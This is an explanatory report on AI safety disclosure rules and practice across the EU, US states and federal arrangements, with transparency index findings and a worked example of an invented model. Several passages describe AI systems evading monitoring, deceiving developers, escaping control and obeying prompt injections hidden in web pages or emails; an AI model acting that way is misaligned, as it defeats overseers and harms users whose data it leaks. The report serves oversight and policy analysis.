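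Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers must make decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it, so the AI Office could see which companies decide alike and which are outliers. Martino Lena also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better science might measure the loss of monitoring more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

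Under the taxonomy, companies would still make their own decisions and would not have to meet any standard in justifying them, so a company could satisfy the format by writing "we judged further testing unnecessary" at every point. Readers would at least know which companies had stopped testing and when, and could ask why a competitor had continued.

Another omission is how much of a model's development was done by other models. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed making firms disclose this, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group had set out a detailed scheme two months earlier in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Large developers would report to the government every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. They would state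 what share of their computing power goes to autonomous research and what share of the results a person examines. Estimates of how many hours of human research the AI replaced would be supplementary, since developers would have to produce them themselves.

Readers can use these figures to judge whether protections keep up with capabilities. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code each day, one change in 1,000 weakens a safety mechanism, and people examine 2% of the changes at random. The agents then make ten harmful changes a day, and reviewers see one about every five days and may not recognise it. ARI would therefore also have developers report whether reviewers can intervene before the company uses the AI's work, have enough time and information to check it, and have real control over the AI's decisions.

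ARI would keep most of these filings confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The think tank IFP also wants Congress to pass a transparency law covering how developers manage the risks of automated research.

### Fixed or flexible fields?

Bommasani and colleagues make the clearest case for fixed fields, arguing that a company that writes its own questions can choose to report only what makes it look good. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that software can compare two suppliers only if their cards have the same fields. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, also argue for standardised topics and formats, so that readers can compare companies and follow each one over time. They go further than Partnership on AI's draft, which leaves the structure optional, although Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope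 consults for it.

Partnership on AI favors flexibility because measures of AI's risks are still at an early stage and many risks are hard to quantify. A form written too soon could make bad measures permanent. For instance, a form that required the easier version of the virology test would have hidden o3's apparent improvement over o1. A form could also leave out new kinds of protection. One designed around filters would have had no place for monitors that read a model's internal activity.

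Fixed forms also encourage superficial answers. The question "Does the system have an output filter?" is easy to standardise but almost useless, because a filter that misses 60% of harmful answers gets the same "yes" as one that misses 1%. Reporting also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that social media companies needed considerable staff and software to produce their reports, and that critics dismissed some of these reports as marketing.

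These objections are strong against a form with 100 permanent questions, but they don't justify leaving everything to the developer. Critics can see a poor measure in a required field and propose a better one, but most readers will never notice if a developer leaves a subject out of a free-form report. Whoever maintains the form can partly solve the problem of outdated measures by revising it on a schedule. Developers could then report the old and new measures together for one round, as Anthropic did with two versions of its virology test, so that readers can still follow the trend.

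The middle position is a small fixed core with free narrative around it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues come closest with their essential and optional components. ARI would fix broad categories in law and let regulators update the definitions, while Martino Lena would fix the points at which a developer must explain itself and leave the explanation open. A core designed to show whether protections match capabilities could be quite short:

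- the system and version, and any users or products exempt from its protections
- the most serious capability threshold the model has reached or may have reached, in each area of risk
- the main safety mechanisms against that danger
- their miss rate and false-alarm rate at the same setting, with the test and its date
- known failures since the last report
- the person who accepted the remaining risk, and what would make them reconsider

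Developers could answer "not measured" if they gave a reason, as in Bommasani and colleagues' design. They could then use the narrative to explain an unusual mechanism or argue that a required number is misleading.

With such a core, the hospital official comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems would find a miss rate for each company's cyber filters, or an admission that the company has none. The official still could not rank the filters unless both had faced the same attacks. But a shared set of attacks would give developers a reason to tune their filters to it. Testers would then need to keep changing the attacks, which would make results harder to compare from year to year.

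## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Most of the disclosure formats proposed so far are voluntary, but several governments require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

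An invented model called Heron can show how these rules differ. Its developer, an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion, plans to release it in Europe and the United States on 19 January 2027. Like the model in the earlier worked example, Heron can break into poorly maintained networks when its safety mechanisms are off, and its filters miss 2% of harmful cyber requests. The hospital official would want to know both facts before choosing Heron.

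### The European Union's three audiences

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, with exceptions for some open-source providers. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Heron's developer used 3 × 10²⁶, 30 times that threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that describes one way to meet these duties.

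Two chapters of the Code cover disclosure. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a developer records basic information about its model, usually in a Model Documentation Form, and keeps old versions for ten years. The form marks whether each item is for regulators or for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk, and the main document developers prepare under it is the Safety and Security Model Report.

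| Reader | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Items it requests, if it gives a legal basis and purpose and strictly needs them | The full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them |
| Companies building on the model | Items marked for them, plus other information they need, normally within 14 days of asking | The public summary |
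| The public | Contact details, and anything else the developer chooses to publish | A summary without sensitive details, where systemic risk makes one necessary |

If the hospital builds its own assistant on Heron, it becomes a downstream provider and can ask for information it needs to understand Heron's capabilities and limitations. This might include the filters' miss rate. The developer could reply that the figure is a trade secret or that the hospital's assistant doesn't depend on it. A hospital that buys a finished product has no such right under the Code.

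### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report covers nearly every step from a model's capabilities to the decision to release it. The developer must already have a safety framework that defines measurable risk tiers by what models can do and describes in general terms the protections for each tier. The report gives the results of all relevant tests and explains how the developer elicited the model's abilities and how its scores compare with people's. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, while STREAM calls for only one sample question.

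The developer describes each safety mechanism, explains why it is robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, and states its limitations. It also compares the risk when protections are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. It then gives a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. Together, these disclosures come close to a safety case. The developer should also report changes that affect how well the protections work. The Code's example is a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read, a problem OpenAI later acknowledged in Astra.

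The AI Office should have the report by the release date. But if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must contain the justification for release but can leave out the test results behind it. Heron could therefore already be on sale when the AI Office first sees evidence that its filters work, which could be as late as 9 February.

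The public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the protections. Heron's developer could write that it filters harmful cyber requests and that testing supported the release, and leave out the 2%. It can also remove details that would weaken its protections or expose sensitive commercial information. A developer can skip the summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

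Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, 3% would be $300 million.

These powers protect people only if the regulator has enough staff to read and question confidential reports that may run to several hundred pages. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10²⁵ limit within a few years.

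### California: trust but verify

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. SB 53's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. Companies also have much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, which governments can check and use to write better rules later. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations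 with a direct interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives companies' filings.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA policy database's copy of the statute, shows what companies must disclose. The law applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its safety duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not the California law.

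A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the protections it applies in response, and how it reviews the adequacy of those protections before release or extensive internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by revising a footnote. A similar change might now require a justification, although a company could argue that it was not material.

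When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the "other steps" it took to comply with its framework. Developers can include all this in an ordinary system card.

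The law mentions safety mechanisms in the release report only indirectly, through those other steps. Heron's developer might satisfy the law by writing, "We applied the cyber safeguards our framework requires," without saying how often the filters fail. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardises the topics but lets each company choose its own tests and measures.

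Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The confidential summaries are the main way California learns about models that never reach customers, such as the research model involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments.

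Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

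A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve certain causes, such as a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes control. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would probably not have qualified, since Anthropic reported no injuries, nothing close to that amount of damage, and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

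SB 53 provides for less verification than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. It protects whistleblowers, bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of the law supports this objection. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require them.

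### What New York and Illinois change in 2027

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's disclosure duties. The governor signed an amended version as the final law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment makes four changes that affect disclosure (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*).

- **More detail.** A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California asks only how it "approaches" them.
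- **Faster incident reports.** The deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
- **A register.** Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed.
- **Power to write rules.** A new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

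Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office's power to make rules may matter more than these penalties, because the office could ask for information on safety mechanisms without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, follows the same model but phases in its duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements from that date, and the law sets no later start date for release reports or for reporting incidents within 72 hours. They don't have to publish a framework until a year later. In 2027, release reports must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though most large developers will already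 have one for California.

Illinois also requires the summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect every company's summaries, but the law doesn't require them to contain comparable figures.

From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements, which include following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Heron's developer could pass with filters that miss 40% of harmful requests if it installed the filters it promised and its framework didn't promise a lower miss rate. The law mostly leaves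 how auditors test such claims to professional standards.

### The federal government's voluntary arrangements

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

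The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

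All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce, and the list doesn't include publishing the auditors' findings. Six companies could each interpret "minimum internal standards" differently. If Heron's developer had signed, it could release the model 12 days before its standards were due.

Separately, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of models before release, after the White House scrapped a draft with 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release, as NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* explains. For Heron, that period would start on 20 December.

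Outsiders do not know what the government tests, what counts as a bad result or what a developer must do about one. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The administration may have good reason to withhold some of it, such as details of tests that use classified knowledge of weapons. But without knowing at least the criteria, the hospital official can't learn anything from the fact that Heron went through the process.

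It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, developers are in effect being licensed under conditions the public cannot see.

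The state laws could also change if Congress acts, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on advanced AI. CSIS nevertheless sees signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

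### Heron's first year

The three states' disclosure duties overlap, so Heron's developer can use one system card as its release report in all of them. The main dates would be as follows.

| Date | What the developer does | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Has statements of ownership and contacts on file in New York and Illinois | State officials; New York publishes the names of filers |
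| By 5 January | Has an approved safety framework under the EU Code | The AI Office, in full |
| 19 January | Publishes a release report, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois | Everyone |
| 19 January | Submits the EU Model Report, or an interim version | The AI Office |
| 9 February | Submits the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one | The AI Office |
| About every three months | Summarises any assessments of risk from internal use | Officials in the three states |
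| By 19 July | Updates the Model Report, unless an exception applies | The AI Office |
| From 1 January 2028 | Publishes a framework under Illinois law and hires an auditor | Everyone sees the framework and, later, a redacted audit report |

Suppose the developer learns on 1 March 2027 that criminals used Heron to break into a delivery company and steal its customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $5 million. Under the EU Code, this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer should send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must explain the cause, including any failure of the filters. None of the three states would require a report, because the incident falls far below their definition of a catastrophe.

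Suppose instead that Heron, working as an agent, escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's equipment, seriously injuring a patient. A report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois, and by 16 March in California and the EU, though the EU's limit could fall to two days if the event seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. In all three states the report is exempt from public records laws, so the official might first hear of the failure from the news.

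### The missing common measure

The table compares what each set of rules asks for. None of them prescribes a common measure of how well a safety mechanism works.

| Rules | Capabilities | Safety mechanisms | Whether the two match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | All relevant test results, methods and random samples | Each mechanism, its robustness and its limitations | A detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk |
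| EU public summary | Main results of the risk assessment | A general description | No separate explanation |
| California | Thresholds in the framework; a summary of risk assessments at release | The approach to mitigations; steps taken under the framework | How the developer reviews whether protections are adequate |
| New York | As in California, with a detailed framework | As in California, with a detailed framework | As in California, with a detailed framework |
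| Illinois | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | As in California, with machine-readable summaries | As in California, with a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | No listed commitment | A roadmap and minimum internal standards | No listed commitment |
| Federal early access | Government access to the model; details withheld | Details withheld | Details withheld |

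The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a standard for testing protections, but it does not name a test, a unit or a passing score. Developers must test their protections under attack, using state-of-the-art techniques, and consider whether the protections work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. They must test a protection more thoroughly the more a release decision depends on it.

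Heron's developer could therefore report that its filters miss 2% of a set of harmful requests, while a rival could report that expert attackers needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Both could comply, and the AI Office could not tell from these figures which filters were stronger. Even the overall estimate of risk can be a word such as "moderate". The AI Office has an advantage over other readers because it receives unredacted reports from several companies and can ask for more samples. It could learn which measures are most informative and encourage developers to use them, even if it never published the scores.

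A measure written into law could become outdated, but a regulator could revise it. New York's new office could ask every large developer for the miss rate and false-alarm rate of its main filters, measured on a test that the office revises each year. SB 53 does not give California's agencies a comparable power to add to what a framework or release report must contain.

### How detailed must a framework be?

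Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list several choices California still has to make, including how detailed safety frameworks should be. The level of detail affects enforcement because all three state laws penalise companies that break their own frameworks, and a company can be found to have broken a commitment only if it is specific enough to test.

Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework that its filters will miss less than 3% of harmful cyber requests, while a rival promises only "appropriate safeguards". After a new jailbreak spreads, both companies' filters miss 4% of these requests. Heron's developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California, but the rival can argue that 4% is still appropriate. If regulators accept both kinds of promise, developers' lawyers have a good reason to remove numbers from the next version of a framework.

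Besides helping attackers, too much detail could discourage improvement, because a company that must publicly justify every material change may keep using a bad test. Specific promises also carry legal risk, though they can earn customers' trust, which may partly offset it. Still, a company required to name the measure, the test and the limit could choose all three, and could change them if it published a reason. The words "in detail" in New York's law might already require companies to name all three. Nobody will know until the office issues rules or a court decides a case, and the law takes effect only 18 days before Heron's release.

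## What do developers disclose in practice?

The largest surveys of what developers publish date from 2025 and early 2026, when most of these laws had not taken effect or had only just done so, so they mainly show what companies disclose by choice. The broadest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Twelve of the 13 had published tests of what their main model could do, but only three had published results on how well its safety mechanisms worked.

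### From listing mechanisms to testing them

Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The questions cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers answered each question independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion.

| What the company disclosed | Number of companies | Which ones |
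|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 | All except Midjourney |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| A list of the model's safety mechanisms | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
| Which risk each mechanism addresses | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Results on how well the mechanisms work | 3 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
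| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 | None |
| How it protects the weights from theft | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |

Google listed its mechanisms but did not link them to particular risks or publish evidence that they worked. Amazon and AI21 Labs explained which risks each mechanism addressed, but they also published no evidence that the mechanisms worked, so readers could not judge whether to rely on them.

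The mechanisms in the middle rows are changes a company makes to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Protections in the finished product have separate indicators, on which the companies earned an average of 75% of the available points. These points were easier to earn because a company could get them by describing its defences against attack or giving customers advice on responsible use, and none required it to report how often a filter fails. The Index therefore can't show how many companies publish their filters' miss rates.

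A yes-or-no score also hides large differences in quality. IBM earned its point for risk tests with a list of seven scores, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, while Anthropic earned the same point with a long system card. Scores for disclosing capability tests have this problem too. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and no company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data.

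The overall scores can mislead a reader who cares mainly about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 out of 100, while OpenAI scored 35. But on the five indicators about a model's safety mechanisms and the security of its weights, OpenAI earned four points and Writer two. Writer's lead came partly from the nine indicators about computing power, where it earned every point and OpenAI earned none. The hospital official comparing suppliers would learn more about safety from the five safety and security indicators than from the total.

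Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap between capabilities and safety. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas published evidence of its risks could help customers who later sue. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table. Companies can still choose to disclose more, as IBM did when it scored 95, the highest total in any edition. However, IBM estimated that one of its models in the same line cost only about $10 million to build. Small models have fewer dangerous capabilities, so IBM's example doesn't show how much the developers of the most capable models could safely publish.

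Disclosure about weight security is more encouraging. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index had published something, in some cases because the researchers asked. They included Anthropic and Google, which had withheld other information on security grounds. But a company could earn the Index's point for weight security by describing its measures, without evidence that they would prevent theft.

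### Why the average score fell

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's announcement of these results, takes its title from a fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69. The three editions differ so much that this fall greatly exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
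| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The original 100 | The researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The same 100 | The companies, in reports to the researchers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | The companies in seven cases, the researchers in six |

The scores behind the earlier rise were not directly comparable either. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same questions but asked companies to submit their own reports. In these reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in openness, but it came from answering a questionnaire, so the documents customers ordinarily read may have improved much less.

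In 2025 the researchers made several of the questions harder. Previously, a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". Now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore lose points.

The list of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new, and they scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine had also taken part in 2024, and their average fell by only five or six points, to about 49. Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average therefore came from the change in the list.

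The smaller fall includes two companies whose scores rose, IBM from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The other seven companies' scores fell, including Meta's from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. Mistral's drop is hard to interpret because the company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and because the model scored in 2024 had open weights, meaning that anyone could download it, while the one scored in 2025 did not. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, so their lower scores are better evidence that they had become less open, although the harder questions may explain part of the change.

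Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing a particular fact. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. More importantly, it disclosed less about how it monitors users. Its 2024 answer, drawn from the GPT-4 system card, explained how automated classifiers and human reviewers identified abuse, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. For o3, the model in the 2025 Index, the researchers found only a much shorter passage about the model refusing to create certain images. OpenAI may well have kept the same monitoring, but readers could not tell from the o3 card.

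The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the companies that declined, one did not consider itself an AI developer and another was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so.

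Companies that talk to the researchers get higher scores. After the initial scoring, the researchers sent each company its results and invited corrections. On average, companies clarified or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points from about 31. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

Reports that companies wrote themselves also scored about twice as high as those the researchers wrote for companies that didn't submit one. One reason is that a company can reveal unpublished facts in its report. But the companies that didn't submit reports also seem to have been somewhat less open already. Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators that depend on public information, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

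Some of the missing points were hard to find. For the six companies that submitted no report, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for information. It found relevant material that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company on average, while the team found material the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked convincing, so an expert still had to check its work. A hospital official with an afternoon to search will miss more than specialists with weeks to spend. A common format would make information easier to find even if companies disclosed nothing new.

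As of early December 2026, there appears to be no 2026 edition, so the newest scores cover models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 and predate most of the legal deadlines.

### Agents built on other companies' models

Many people now use models through agents that do tasks such as filling in web forms or updating a company's records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information about 30 widely used agents up to 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

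The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including eight on safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), but for only 92 of the 1,110 other fields (about 8%), such as price, tools and ownership. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

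For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Yet nine agents came with published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety results.

Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because for Claude Code they cite a section on agents in the card for Opus 4.5, which is a model. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the only two with dedicated cards. The distinction between models and agents matters because an agent might run a harmful command that a model would only write.

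The University of Cambridge's announcement of the research, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The evidence that disclosure lags is strong, but the danger is harder to judge, because an empty field means only that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private. One of the eight fields is for known incidents, so that field can also be empty because nothing has gone wrong. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Since developers' replies raised scores so much in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, more replies might have filled some of these gaps too.

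Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, shows why the gaps matter. Staufer and colleagues rate agents' independence on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. They place Comet at levels 4 to 5. Once users give it a task, they cannot easily intervene until it finishes.

The researchers found no published methods or results from any safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing, no capability benchmarks and no description of a sandbox or other containment. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. But without safety results for Comet itself, customers could not tell how well its defences worked in the product.

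Security researchers had already shown in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. They also found that an attacker could use a specially written link to extract data from services the user had connected. At a hospital, those services might include an email account or a calendar containing patients' names. A useful disclosure would state how many hidden instructions Perplexity tested, how many Comet obeyed, and what it could have done as a result.

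OpenAI published more than this for ChatGPT Agent. The agent's card covers attempts to get past its protections, biological and cyber risks, and its ability to act alone. The agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as making a payment. It also operates somewhat less independently than Comet. In these examples, then, Comet had less human supervision and less public safety evidence. Comet may have changed since the survey ended, so this comparison applies only to the end of 2025.

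### When no one describes the whole system

OpenAI had an advantage in writing its card because it makes both the model and the agent. Most companies in the survey instead build on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Each company then controls only part of the system, so its report can be accurate about that part and still leave out the most important risk.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, involves at least three parties. OpenAI supplies the models. HubSpot supplies templates, access to business data and a layer of protective software. The customer writes the instructions, chooses what starts the agent and decides which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval.

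HubSpot's published safety information is mostly about security and compliance. It lists certifications and names the firm that tested its systems by trying to break into them, but the researchers found no methods or results from that test. The certifications are relevant to a hospital that needs to know how a supplier protects its data, but they don't show whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction in an email.

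Suppose the hospital uses a platform of this kind to build an agent that sorts incoming email. The model's developer reports that the model obeyed 1% of hidden instructions in tests. If ten emails containing such instructions arrive each day, and the tests resemble real attacks, the agent will obey about one every ten days. The result might be a misfiled email if the agent can only label messages, but it could be a serious leak if the agent can send patient records without approval.

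The model's developer knows the 1% figure but not which tools the hospital has connected. The platform's maker knows how its protective software works but may not know how the hospital has set up the agent. The hospital knows its own settings but cannot inspect the model. All three could publish honest reports without anyone having estimated the chance of a leak.

Staufer and colleagues point out that one benefit of depending on a few model families is that testers can concentrate on understanding them. Those tests are a useful starting point, and it would be wasteful for every small company to repeat them. But they cannot replace tests of the finished agent, because its risks also depend on its tools, its memory and how much it may do without asking. A buyer who sees only the model's system card could easily conclude that someone has tested the whole product.

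The company that sells the finished agent is probably best placed to write the overall account. It chooses the model, the available tools and the default settings, and under the EU's Code of Practice it can ask the model's developer for the information it needs. It can't test every arrangement its customers might create, but it could report results for the default settings and the riskiest settings it allows, and list the changes that would make those results unreliable. In the email example, giving the agent permission to send records without approval would be near the top of that list.

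### Model cards for open weights

Responsibility is split even further with open-weight models, because anyone can run them without the developer's filters or retrain them to remove their refusals. The developer usually cannot see who is using a model or take it back. Many of these models are also too small to fall under the strictest parts of the EU and California laws, so the model card may be the only safety information a user gets.

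*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 498 had some kind of model card. The researchers found safety-specific content for 376 models (75.2%), but an acceptable-use policy for only 106 (21.2%).

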